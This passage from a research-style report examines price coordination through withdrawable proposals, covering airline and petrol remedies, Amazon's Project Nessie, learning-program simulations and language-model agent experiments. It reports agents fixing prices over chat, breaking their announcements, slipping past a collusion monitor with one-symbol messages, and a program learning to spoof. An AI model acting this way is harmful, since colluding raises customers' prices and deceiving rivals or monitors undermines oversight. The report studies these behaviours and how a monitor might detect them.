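Publishing prices could help to make leading a price increase expensive, but it also creates a problem that did not arise under the Australian settlement. If drivers could have seen every station's price every 15 minutes, Coles could probably have seen them too, and its promise to leave the service would have had little effect. Byrne and colleagues therefore favour measures that raise the cost of leading without letting the excluded retailers see each other's prices.

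Nobody has tested the removal of two large retailers in a real market. The model also assumes that a retailer gains immediately by joining an increase, which is plausible when petrol is selling close to cost. Seller B in the earlier illustration, by contrast, earns more on the day by staying at $10 than by following. Retailers in the model also can't withdraw an increase. That suits Melbourne, where failed increases were extremely rare, but it means the model covers who leads an increase and not the brief signals that came first.

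### Binding offers and minimum durations

The European Commission's 2016 settlement with the container lines was meant to make announcements more useful to customers. For three years, the lines could not announce just the amount or percentage of an increase. They had to publish the main parts of the total price, no more than 31 days before it took effect, and treat the published figure as a maximum.

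This restriction was fairly weak. The lines had usually given three to five weeks' notice already, so the 31-day limit left rivals nearly as much time to respond. The announced price was also only a maximum, so a line that announced $2,000 could still charge $1,500 if its rivals did not follow, and could abandon an increase as easily as before. But it could not raise its price above $2,000 to match a rival that had announced more. That made low announcements riskier and might have encouraged lines to announce high prices and then discount them.

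Britain's competition authority restricted a similar practice among cement producers, which used to send all their customers the same letter announcing a general price increase. Since 2016, each letter has had to be about the price that the particular customer pays. The customer learns more from such a letter, and rivals who see it can learn much less. In American spectrum auctions, the FCC later made bidders choose from a list of amounts, so they could no longer put market numbers in the last digits of their bids. It also let each bidder withdraw bids in only two rounds, which prevented long exchanges of messages through withdrawals.

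Other rules set how long a price must last or when it may rise. Since 2011 Austrian petrol stations have been able to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. A station can therefore reverse a noon increase a few minutes later, but it can't try another until the next day. Perth's 24-hour rule is stricter because it also delays cuts, but BP still led its rivals to a common pricing pattern under it.

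### Which restriction has worked best?

The evidence is uneven, and the four main types of remedy have never faced each other in the same market.

| Remedy | Main example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on advance announcements | American airlines, 1994 | Prices fell during the investigation and rose after the settlement |
| Binding offer | Container lines, 2016 | No clear estimate of the effect on freight rates |
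| Minimum duration | Perth petrol stations, 2001 | Margins roughly doubled after March 2010, with the rule in force throughout |
| Wider publication | Melbourne petrol stations, 2016 | Almost no new apps for drivers, and joint increases continued |

None of these results shows a lasting fall in prices, but they don't show that the remedies were useless either. Perth's margins rose nine years after its rule began, so the rule is very unlikely to have caused the increase by itself. Melbourne's drivers never really received the information that was supposed to help them.

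Sellers may also no longer need proposals by the time a regulator acts. Turner (2023), in *The Impact of Cartel Dissolution on Prices*, studied airlines that had secretly fixed the fuel surcharge on air cargo from about 1999 until police and regulators raided their offices in February 2006. Under the cartel's formula, every airline was supposed to add about five cents a kilogram when an index of jet fuel prices stayed above a set level for two weeks. After the raids the airlines paid billions of dollars in fines and damages, but surcharges did not fall, even after accounting for fuel prices, and stayed close to what the formula implied. Some airlines still displayed their own versions of the formula on their websites, so each could work out, without asking, what the others would probably charge.

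Turner suggests that the authorities should have banned fuel surcharges, or at least stopped airlines from citing an index when announcing changes. The passenger airlines may have been in a similar position in 1994, after years of learning how their rivals responded. Enforcement doesn't always fail this way. Turner cites two studies in which petrol prices fell after Canada investigated retailers who had been telephoning one another, but also an older study of 25 cartels in which prices typically rose in the four years after an indictment.

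Banning free proposals still has the strongest support in theory, but under the airline order, airlines could still attempt price increases while risking only a day's sales. Requiring increases to stay in effect longer would make each attempt more expensive, though customers would also pay mistaken increases for longer.

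## Do pricing programs already probe rivals in this way?

Some pricing programs raise a price as part of a strategy that relies on rivals following, and the best evidence of this comes from online retail. There is less evidence that they withdraw the increase when nobody follows. Programs that learn by trial and error have reached high prices in many simulations, but mostly without making anything like a proposal. None of these programs uses language, so they can communicate only through prices.

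A program can make a proposal cheap by reversing it within minutes or by making it when few customers are buying. If seller A in the earlier illustration makes only 1 percent of its daily sales between 4 and 5 in the morning, being the only seller to charge $12 during that hour costs it $1.60 instead of $6.67. The rival's program still detects the new price because it runs all night.

### Resetting prices while customers sleep

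Many sellers on Amazon's marketplace pay a repricing service to set their prices. Amazon lists all offers for the same product on one page and gives one of them the "Buy Box", which contains the main purchase buttons. About 83 percent of purchases go through it, and the cheapest offer usually wins it. When one of the leading offers changes, Amazon notifies the services within seconds.

Musolff studied these programs in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, using data from one repricing company that received 1.3 billion notifications about 860,000 products between August 2018 and March 2020. Most repricing programs follow one of two simple rules. An undercutting program charges slightly less than the cheapest rival, but never goes below a minimum its owner chooses. A resetting program also undercuts until it reaches its minimum, then jumps to a maximum price.

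The jump works because an undercutting rival follows it automatically. If the resetting program raises its price from $10 to $12, a program set to charge slightly less than the cheapest rival moves to $11.99. The undercutting program's owner has in effect accepted every such increase in advance, perhaps without realising it.

Musolff gives the example of a running shoe with two main sellers, Amazon and a competitor. The competitor undercut Amazon in small steps and Amazon matched each cut, until Amazon raised its price and the competitor soon followed. On average, the cycle took 100 minutes and moved the price by only 10 cents. Each seller took about three to four minutes to react. The price stayed high throughout, and the competitor's profit margin was about 35 percent, although both sold the same shoe.

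Other cycles last a day. Musolff identified 434,000 of these. In almost all of them, sellers reset their prices between 1 and 9 am Chicago time, mostly around 4 am, when sales are lowest. One repricing company advertised that a nightly reset to the maximum price can "help drive prices back up across all competition".

The nightly reset is very close to a reversible proposal. In the morning the program goes back to undercutting the cheapest rival, so its price stays high if the rival also raised its price overnight and returns to its old level if the rival didn't. The program therefore needs no separate instruction to withdraw. A program that resets only when it reaches its minimum price may not withdraw at all. Under the simplest version of that rule, it stays at its maximum for as long as the rival's price stays low.

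Repricing tools lower prices at first. Musolff estimates that sellers who start using one cut their prices by about 17 percent, and that market prices fall by almost 10 percent. But when a seller adopts a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rise by 11.4 percent. If both changes happened in the same market, they would roughly cancel out, but the two estimates describe different events, so this is only a rough guide to customers' overall gain or loss.

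Sellers choose when to adopt resetting, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. An earlier version of the study addressed this by looking at days when the repricing company's system was overloaded and skipped resets that sellers had scheduled. On days when the reset went ahead, the seller's own price was 7.7 percent higher than on days when it was skipped, the Buy Box price was 1.9 percent higher, and competitors' prices were 1.2 percent higher on average. The overloads depended mainly on activity in unrelated products, so this is good evidence that the resets themselves led rivals to raise their prices. These effects are smaller than 11.4 percent, possibly because they cover only about a day.

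Musolff also models how high a resetting seller would raise its price. Suppose production costs nothing and customers would take 20 units for free but buy one fewer for each dollar of price, so that a monopolist would charge $10. Against an undercutting rival, the resetting seller does best by raising its price to $16 and letting the price fall to $4 before raising it again. Together the two sellers earn 88 percent of what a monopolist would, and customers pay more than the monopoly price about half the time. But two resetting programs competing against each other end up charging no more than their costs, because neither can punish the other for undercutting.

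Cycles were still fairly rare in Musolff's data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool. More than one company's tools seem to be simple. Bramante's doctoral research also found commercial repricing programs less sophisticated than expected, though even simple ones could behave collusively under certain conditions.

### Project Nessie

Amazon had its own program for raising prices, code-named Project Nessie. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon began testing in the early 2010s whether other stores' programs copied its prices, and learned that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". Nessie predicted how likely the cheapest rival store was to follow a price increase on a given product, and raised prices where rivals were most likely to follow. Amazon kept the higher price once they followed.

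Rivals often took time to respond, leaving Amazon alone at the higher price. According to the FTC, Amazon considered the increases worthwhile if rivals followed at least 20 percent of the time. If that was the break-even point, a successful increase earned about five times what an attempt cost. Seller A would face a similar trade-off if it had to wait five days for a price that lasted 30 days.

In April 2018, customers spent almost $194 million on more than 8 million items priced by Nessie. Amazon estimated that the program added $334 million to its profits that year, and more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. If April was a typical month, the extra profit in 2018 came to about $3.50 an item, or 14 percent of the price. These figures exclude any extra that shoppers paid at stores that followed Amazon's price increases.

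The FTC describes Nessie's price increases and rivals matching them, but does not mention Amazon reversing increases that rivals ignored. The Wall Street Journal reported the reversals. According to TechSpot's summary of that report, the program automatically restored Amazon's usual price when stores such as Target did not raise theirs. This is plausible because Amazon normally matched lower prices, but it is less well documented than the rest. The FTC does describe a different kind of withdrawal, in which Amazon switched the whole program on and off at least eight times. Amazon paused it during the holidays and its Prime Day sale because of "increased media focus and customer traffic", not because of how rivals responded.

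Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle said the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie, which he said was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low (Insurance Journal, 2023). He added that the tool ran for a few years on some products, "didn't work as intended", and had ended several years earlier, Courthouse News reported.

Amazon's explanation is plausible, because programs that keep matching or undercutting one another can drive prices very low, and marketplace sellers use resets for the same reason. But a price increase meant to end a price war works only if rivals follow it, so Amazon's stated purpose is compatible with the FTC's allegation. The FTC also alleges that Nessie raised prices on products Amazon was already selling at a profit, which fits poorly with the aim of correcting unsustainably low prices. In January 2022, a senior Amazon executive asked about turning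 on "our old friend Nessie" again, which would be surprising if the tool had failed.

Amazon also follows its rivals' price increases. The UCLA Anderson Review describes data collected by a researcher named Kim, which show that Amazon had a roughly 10 percent chance of raising a price when it wasn't responding to a rival, and a more than 30 percent chance shortly after a rival had raised its price for the same product. A shared rise in costs could explain part of that difference.

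The FTC challenged Nessie under Section 5, which requires no agreement between Amazon and the stores that followed. Amazon argued that the agency may not sue under Section 5 alone. Judge John Chun refused to dismiss the federal claims in an order that became public in October 2024, according to the law firm BCLP. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, criticised the ruling and described the Nessie claim as alleging that Amazon had facilitated tacit coordination. In March 2025 Chun rejected several states' consumer-protection claims about Nessie. Legal Newsline quotes his reasoning that Amazon used the program to charge prices "that other online stores would match".

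No court has yet decided whether Nessie was illegal. The trial, which mostly concerns other Amazon practices, is due to begin on 29 March 2027 without a jury. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that both sides filed their latest answers on 25 November 2026 and that their replies are due on 23 December. The trial date could still move. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a California case should push it back.

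### Why fast programs might make collusion hard to avoid

The stores that followed Nessie had programs that copied Amazon's prices. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, explain why a seller might choose such a program even though it gives a rival so much influence. They conclude that when two sellers use fast programs, some collusion is inevitable.

In Lamba and Zhuk's model, a program is a rule that gives a seller's price for every price its rival might charge. If the only prices are $10 and $12, there are four possible programs: always charge $10, always charge $12, copy the rival, or do the opposite. The programs react almost instantly, but each seller can replace its program only occasionally, at random times. Until a seller replaces its program, its rival can rely on it to follow the same rule. Lamba and Zhuk call this temporary commitment.

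Suppose A's program always charges $10. B earns $400 a day whether its own program always charges $10 or copies A, but copying earns B more later. When A next has a chance to change its program, it will find that each seller earns $400 a day if A stays at $10 and $540 if A moves to $12. A therefore moves to $12 and installs a copying program too, so that B can't gain by undercutting, and both sellers stay at $12.

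In the usual theory of repeated competition, charging $10 every day is as stable as charging $12. Here it isn't, because either seller can start the move to $12 without any loss. With two prices, Lamba and Zhuk prove that the high price is the only lasting outcome if

π(high, low) + π(low, high) < π(high, high) + π(low, low),

where π is a seller's profit and its own price comes first. The illustration satisfies this condition, since 240 + 600 is less than 540 + 400. With some other profit figures, the sellers may instead take turns undercutting each other. When there are many possible prices, both sellers earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns roughly half of a monopolist's profit or more.

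B's copying program is a standing offer to follow A's price, and it costs B nothing while A stays at $10. A's move to $12 is the proposal, and A's own copying program would withdraw it by returning to $10 if B's price stayed there. A seller in the model can also probe its rival directly before choosing a program, by trying each possible price and seeing how the rival's program responds. This takes less than two minutes with 100 prices and a reaction time of one second, but it would take more than five hours with the running-shoe sellers' reaction times.

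The result assumes that there are only two sellers and that each can discover exactly what the other's program does. The model ignores profits lost during testing and while prices adjust, so in the model a seller loses nothing by exposing itself. It also excludes programs whose prices keep cycling, on the grounds that such cycles are rare in practice. Musolff's data contradict that, although Lamba and Zhuk show that their two-price result still holds when they allow cycles.

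More importantly, the model assumes that each seller responds only to its rival's current program. When Lamba and Zhuk drop this assumption, many more outcomes become possible, including continued conflict. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong for real markets, but the model shows how rapid copying can remove the need for a leader to take a risk.

Assad and colleagues found that where two German petrol stations competed, margins rose by about 28 percent if both adopted pricing software and did not rise if only one did. They inferred adoption from changes in how stations priced and did not see the software itself, so the higher margins could come from probing, copying or something the programs had learned.

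### What learning programs do

A copying or resetting program follows a rule that a person chose. A learning program works out its own rule from results. The usual type in pricing research is called Q-learning. It keeps a table with a score for each price it could charge after each recent combination of prices. After every round, it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next round).

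The learning rate α determines how fast scores change, and δ is the weight on future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes tries one at random. These random trials become rarer over time.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price without being told to collude. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated, and then both raised their prices again. The paper describes "a finite phase of punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation", a phrase that Lamba and Zhuk quote.

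This shows how the programs maintained a high price, but not how they first reached it. During training, a program raises and lowers its price at random, and it doesn't hold a higher price while waiting for a rival to respond. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one round every 200 seconds, half a million rounds would take more than three years.

*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) found behavior closer to a learned proposal. Two Q-learning programs took turns setting prices. When they had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a single high one. With more prices, they increasingly produced cycles in which one program jumped to a high price and the two then undercut each other. The jump resembles the resets on Amazon, but it is part of a routine that both programs have already learned. The cycles don't show that a program would withdraw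 the increase if its rival didn't respond.

Later studies found high prices even without threats. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran and colleagues pair a learning seller with one that chooses its prices knowing how the learner will adapt. An example with invented numbers shows how the second seller, B, can raise prices without reacting to the learner, A. Each unit costs $6, and customers buy from the cheaper seller as long as it charges no more than $12. In each round, B charges $12 or $8.80 with equal probability. A can win every customer at $8.79, for a profit of $2.79 each, or charge $11.99 and win half the time, for an average of almost $3. A learns to charge $11.99. B then makes all its sales at $8.80, and customers pay about $10.40 on average, far above cost. B never punishes A, and its high prices aren't offers, because it charges them however A responds.

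Programs can also reach high prices when each tests prices as if it had no rival, as Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) find in *Algorithmic collusion*. When sales give a clear signal of how good a price is, two such programs can end up testing high and low prices at the same times. In the illustration, each program would then record profits of $540 at $12 and $400 at $10, and so favor $12. It would rarely record the $600 it could earn by undercutting. When sales are noisier, the tests don't line up and prices end up at the competitive level.

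Some researchers think that much of the reported collusion comes from the learning method. Suppose two Q-learning programs that care only about current profit both charge $12. Each scores $12 at 540 and $10 at 400, a score left over from when both charged $10. If one program cut its price to $10 while the other stayed at $12, it would earn $600, but at a learning rate of 0.15, one such trial would raise its score for $10 only to 430. It would need eight such trials before $10 scored higher than $12, and by then it may have almost stopped experimenting. Both programs can stay at $12 because their scores are out of date.

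In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that programs that learned only from the price they had charged could end up near the monopoly price, even when they gave no weight to future profits. Threats of later punishment therefore cannot explain the result. When the programs also calculated what other prices would have earned against the same rival, prices fell to the competitive level. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, similarly attribute the high prices in their simulations of electricity storage to too little experimentation.

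This criticism doesn't fully explain the retaliation that Calvano and colleagues observed, since outdated scores alone wouldn't obviously lead a program to punish a price cut and then return to the higher price. Customers pay too much whether the threat of retaliation or a learning error keeps the price high, but a high price caused by a learning error is probably more fragile, because a rival with a better program could profit by undercutting it.

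## Do language-model agents discover reversible proposals by themselves?

Unlike a repricing program, a language-model agent can state a plan in words and has probably been trained on text about cartels. Researchers have found that such agents often charge more than the competitive price, and that many try to fix prices when they can message one another. But an agent could do both without using a reversible proposal. It is harder to tell whether an agent that can only make public offers would announce a price rise, watch its rival, and withdraw the rise if the rival did not raise its own price. No published experiment seems to isolate that behaviour, although several come close.

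### High prices without messages

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, but not the formula that turned prices into sales. It also wrote notes on its plans and insights, which it could read in the next round. The agents could not send messages. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. With costs of 1 per unit, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximized the sellers' combined profit was about 1.93.

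The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two versions of the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profit. The other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. Without the reminder, they were much higher, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. Agents that had not received the reminder could already state, when asked, that lower prices sell more. The reminder therefore seems to have shifted the agents' attention without giving them new information. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

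The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, which is less than 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. The reset also erased the agent's insights, which alone may have changed the price. But the same reset with a sentence about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038, so the wording did affect prices.

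Fear of a price war can explain why an agent doesn't cut its price, but not how two agents reach a high price. The agents also responded only weakly to each other after round 100. If one agent's price was 10 cents higher, the other's price in the next round was about 1 cent higher on average without the reminder and 0.2 cents higher with it. An agent that tried a higher price for one round to see if the other would match it would usually have seen almost no response. The estimate is weak evidence about the early rounds, when the agents were still looking for a price.

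In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) show how much the result depends on which agents are competing. They used open-source DeepSeek-R1 models and varied how far ahead each agent should plan, how much it could see of its rivals' past prices, and how large the model was.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
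| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory of repeated competition, in which collusion depends on patience and on noticing price cuts. More surprisingly, when the models differed in size, the larger one set the high price and the smaller one followed, so the difference in ability seems to have determined which one led. This pair took much longer to reach the high price than two equal models did. In further tests, GPT-5-mini agents behaved similarly and responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

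Four sellers can do much better than 11 percent with other models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) took the cheapest model from each of four companies, set its reasoning to the minimum, and ran 220 markets of four sellers for 200 rounds each. Markets with four Claude agents captured 79 percent of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 72 percent for four Gemini agents and 24 percent for four DeepSeek agents. Four GPT agents captured nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. If the four sellers in the DeepSeek-R1 study had faced the same demand, their 11 percent increase would have been about 29 percent of the possible gain. This is close to DeepSeek's 24 percent, so the two studies' results may differ mainly because they tested different models.

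The mixed markets offer the best evidence on what an agent does when it leads. Gemini opened at the highest price and settled highest, while the other models priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. As a result, it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, whose profits depended partly on its restraint. A seller making a reversible proposal would have lowered its price when its rivals didn't match it. Gemini also started high, so it never had to raise its price from a competitive level and wait to see whether its rivals followed.

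The agents had little to lose by trying this compared with what they could gain. Under the demand formula that Lee used, a seller alone at the monopoly price would earn about 0.02 a round instead of 0.08, but 0.20 if the other three followed. If all four then kept that price for 20 rounds, a 3 percent chance that the others would follow would be enough to make one round alone worthwhile.

Language-model agents can also lead simpler programs to higher prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that agents facing a program that always undercuts quickly found they could stop prices from falling to cost by setting a high price, because the program then raised its own price to just below theirs. Undercutting programs on Amazon follow a competitor's nightly reset in much the same way. When only language-model agents competed, prices ranged from nearly the monopoly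 level to the competitive level, depending on the set-up. Agents that saw summaries of past prices instead of the full record found it harder to coordinate.

### What agents do with a message channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared ten sessions in which each seller could message the other sellers every round with ten in which sellers could not. In each session, five GPT-4.1 sellers and five GPT-4.1 buyers traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Every trader could post one offer and trade one lot per round. A computer matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each trade's price halfway between the two.

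Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asks became more alike over time. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but this difference is uncertain because there were so few sessions, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at $451 instead of $613, though this difference is also uncertain. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests roughly 43 trades a session with messages and 79 without. The sellers seem to have agreed on high prices that buyers often refused to pay.

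A threat from the sellers' own company had a larger effect than messages did. When the chief executive warned in a note that sellers with poor profit margins would be "decommissioned", the average price rose to $96.26. With a monitor instead of the threat, it fell to $86.24. The monitor warned sellers against collusion and, if it found any, limited their messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent a single symbol, such as a downward arrow. Sellers could also write a price such as 96.50 in five characters, and everyone could still see the public asks.

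Sellers in another simulated auction tried to fix prices without any instruction to do so. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes games with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The instructions explained how to send messages but did not suggest what to use them for. Another model, o3, read the logs and scored each game out of ten for evidence of anticompetitive conduct. Games scored at least seven 75 percent of the time with Grok 4, 71 percent with DeepSeek R1, 36 percent with Claude Opus 4 and 23 percent with GPT-4o. These scores show that agents often tried to coordinate, but not how much more the buyers paid, because the post does not compare prices with and without the seller chat.

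Many of the messages were proposals that the sender could withdraw without penalty. A Grok 4 seller suggested a minimum ask of $25 and added "Agree?" A DeepSeek V3 seller proposed raising asks to $50, and later to $55, $60, $65, $70 and $80. An agent that can ask its rivals directly has little reason to signal with a public price. Experiments with a chat channel therefore can't show whether agents would discover how to make proposals through public prices if they couldn't chat.

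The agents' messages also seem to lack threats, which helped people collude. The students in Cooper and Kühn's experiment cheated much less after receiving an explicit threat. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), two trading agents could exchange messages of up to 30 words. With the small model Qwen3-8B, 71 percent of messages proposed acting together. But no message in any of the four runs contained words such as "punish", "retaliate" or "cheat". Larger models might make threats more readily, and a few sellers in the LessWrong auctions did urge one another to "hold firm".

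Messages help far more when the agents' interests coincide. Stag Hunt is a game like the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to invest in software. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot study of it with four players, each running a different model. Cooperation rose from zero to 96.7 percent when each player could first send a single word.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran a much larger test, with more than 19,000 pairs of small open models playing Stag Hunt and three other games for ten rounds. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages, and 18.9 percent of the time when both could send a sentence before acting. With messages, both players chose the cooperative action more often.

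Two of the four models account for most of that drop. Without messages, 91.5 percent of the Qwen agents changed their action after every round, even in a game where one action was always better. This can mislead anyone looking for reversible proposals, because an agent that switches between a high and a low price every round will seem to propose and withdraw even if it ignores its rival.

### Public offers that agents can take back

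Sellers in the metal auction could already make reversible proposals, because each could replace or withdraw its public ask every round, with or without messages. A seller could ask for $98, see whether the others raised their asks, and lower its own a round later, having lost at most one trade. But when sellers could not send messages, their asks stayed above the competitive level for only about ten rounds, so the option to withdraw was not enough to keep prices high in that market. It may still have helped, but Agrawal and colleagues had no condition with binding asks for comparison. A seller may also lower its ask to attract a buyer rather than to respond to its rivals.

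*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a suitable design by separating what agents planned, announced and did. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, and the agents then took turns announcing an action. Each agent chose what to do after seeing all the announcements. Announcing an action did not reduce an agent's payoff or commit the agent to that action.

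Agents broke between 0 and 98.6 percent of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, where each player gains by ordering an expensive dish that the others help pay for. Llama 4 broke its announcements about as often in the same game, but its agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

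The design had no step for an agent to tell the others it had changed its mind. For two sellers, that step makes a large difference. If A openly withdraws its $12 proposal, both sellers charge $10 and earn $400 each. If A silently drops it after B has moved to $12, A earns $600 and B earns $240. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), which classifies negotiations between agents, counts a commitment as broken only if the agent gave no public warning and did not retract or renegotiate it first. A study of reversible proposals could use the same rule to separate withdrawals from lies.

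Two sellers running different models might also fail to coordinate because one doesn't recognise that the other is making an offer. Shi and colleagues found that some models treated announcements as binding while others ignored them. The resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

Other designs contain only part of what a test would need. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a protocol in which sellers make nonbinding announcements to one another before listing their goods. But each seller announces only once per round, and names a type of strategy instead of a price. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents negotiate contracts in advance, and the experimenters' system enforces the terms automatically. That setup could be a model for the binding side of a comparison.

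*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) studies learning agents that don't use language. They can propose a joint plan, which takes effect only if every agent commits to it. If any agent declines, all are free to act as they like. Proposing a plan is as safe for these agents as filing a future fare was for the airlines. But a rejected plan lapses automatically, so no agent has to decide whether to withdraw it. And once every agent commits, the plan is binding, whereas an airline could still back out after its rivals had agreed.

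### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test could use the two sellers at $10, with no chat channel and a wider range of prices. Only the rule about announcements would differ between conditions:

| Condition | What happens before each day's sales | Cost to A if it proposes $12 and B stays at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements | Both sellers choose their prices at the same time | $160 a day |
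| Binding offers | A seller can post a price, which it must then charge that day | $160 a day |
| Offers that can be withdrawn | A seller can post a price, see the response and change it | Nothing |

The models, instructions, payoffs and number of turns should be the same in every condition. Otherwise, agents that can revise their offers would get more turns, and might do better simply because they have more chances to think. The experimenters could give agents in the binding condition the same extra turns but let them only restate their offers.

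If A always made the last announcement of the day, it could wait for B to go to $12 and then drop back to $10. The experimenters could prevent this by putting prices into effect only after a turn in which neither seller changes anything, as the FCC did to close bidding in its spectrum auctions.

The main results would be the price that the sellers reach and how often a seller withdraws its proposal after its rival refuses. Withdrawals may be rare in the most successful markets, because a rival that expects the seller to withdraw will match the proposal immediately, so the seller will never need to withdraw it. Counting withdrawals alone would therefore understate the importance of reversible proposals in those markets.

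The reset method that Fish and colleagues used offers a way round this. The experimenters could stop a run just after a seller has proposed a higher price and continue it twice, once with a rival that matches and once with a rival that stays at $10. What the proposer does in each case would help to distinguish several kinds of behaviour:

| If the rival matches | If the rival refuses | Most likely explanation |
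|---|---|---|
| Keeps the higher price | Withdraws | A reversible proposal |
| Keeps the higher price | Keeps the higher price | Leading without a threat, as Gemini mostly did |
| Withdraws | Keeps the higher price | Luring the rival up in order to undercut it |
| Withdraws | Withdraws | Switching whatever the rival does, as Qwen often did |

The test could be small. If agents withdraw after half of all refusals and a fifth of all matches, 40 independent markets of each kind would give the experimenters about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They should classify what the agents do rather than rely on the reasons the agents give. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies, in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, that reading an agent's reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

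Higher prices in the third condition would show that the option to withdraw helps agents coordinate, even if they never plan to use it that way. If agents withdrew after refusals but prices stayed at $10, they would have found the routine without getting their rivals to respond. Running the same three conditions in a game where coordination harms no one, such as choosing a common technical standard, would also be useful. An agent that uses withdrawable offers there as well has probably learned a general way to coordinate, and banning such offers would then also hinder useful coordination.

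Another variation would change how long an offer must stand before its maker can withdraw it. Agents that weigh the cost of proposing an increase should do so less often when the offer must stand longer.

### Can an agent discover something it has read about?

The government's complaint against the airlines, the court papers and many academic accounts are public, so a large language model may well have been trained on them. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that such documents influence how models set prices. They point out that each new antitrust case adds to this material and could make the behaviour more common.

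Customers pay the same price whether an agent recalls the practice or works it out itself. A manager who learned it from the airline case could likewise use it to raise fares without having discovered it. The origin matters more for predicting what agents will do next. An agent that recalls a known example may use the practice mainly in similar markets, while one that can work it out from the payoffs might use it anywhere, including in forms that nobody has described and no rule covers.

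Some experiments encourage agents to use what they learned in training. The instructions in the metal auction told sellers to plan with "prior research of game theory, logic, and market economics", so a seller that colluded was partly following its instructions. The pricing agents in the two-seller GPT-4 experiment received no such hint, although they were presumably trained on the same textbooks.

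Experimenters could make recall less useful by describing the market in unfamiliar terms, with numbered options in place of prices and no mention of sellers. They could also use payoffs like those in the software example, where an irrevocable commitment works better than an offer that can be withdrawn. An agent that only imitates the airlines might still make an offer it can withdraw, while one that understands the payoffs should commit. The variation in exposure time would serve a similar purpose.

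A more direct approach would be to remove the relevant documents from a model's training data. Finance researchers already train models only on text published before a given year, so that the models can't "predict" events they have read about (Ren and colleagues describe several examples). But a model trained without antitrust cases would still have read many stories in which people haggle, bluff and take back an offer. No practical filter could remove all of these, so even if the agent made reversible proposals, there would be some doubt about whether it had invented the routine or adapted it.

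Programs that learn only from profit avoid that problem because they have no published cases to copy. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a program that learned to trade by trial and error in a simulated stock market. Once it could place and cancel orders, it discovered spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of filling them, to move the price. Spoofing misleads other traders, whereas a reversible proposal invites them to follow, so the example shows only that a program can learn by itself to exploit offers it can cancel.

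## How could a monitor recognise a coordinating proposal?

An honest seller may announce a price rise and then drop it for several reasons. Its supplier may cancel a planned cost increase, customers may want early notice of a rise that turns out to be unnecessary, or somebody may type 110 instead of 11. A monitor is a person or program that reviews agents' actions, messages or reasoning for signs of coordination. It will find these innocent cases in the same records as the proposals it is looking for.

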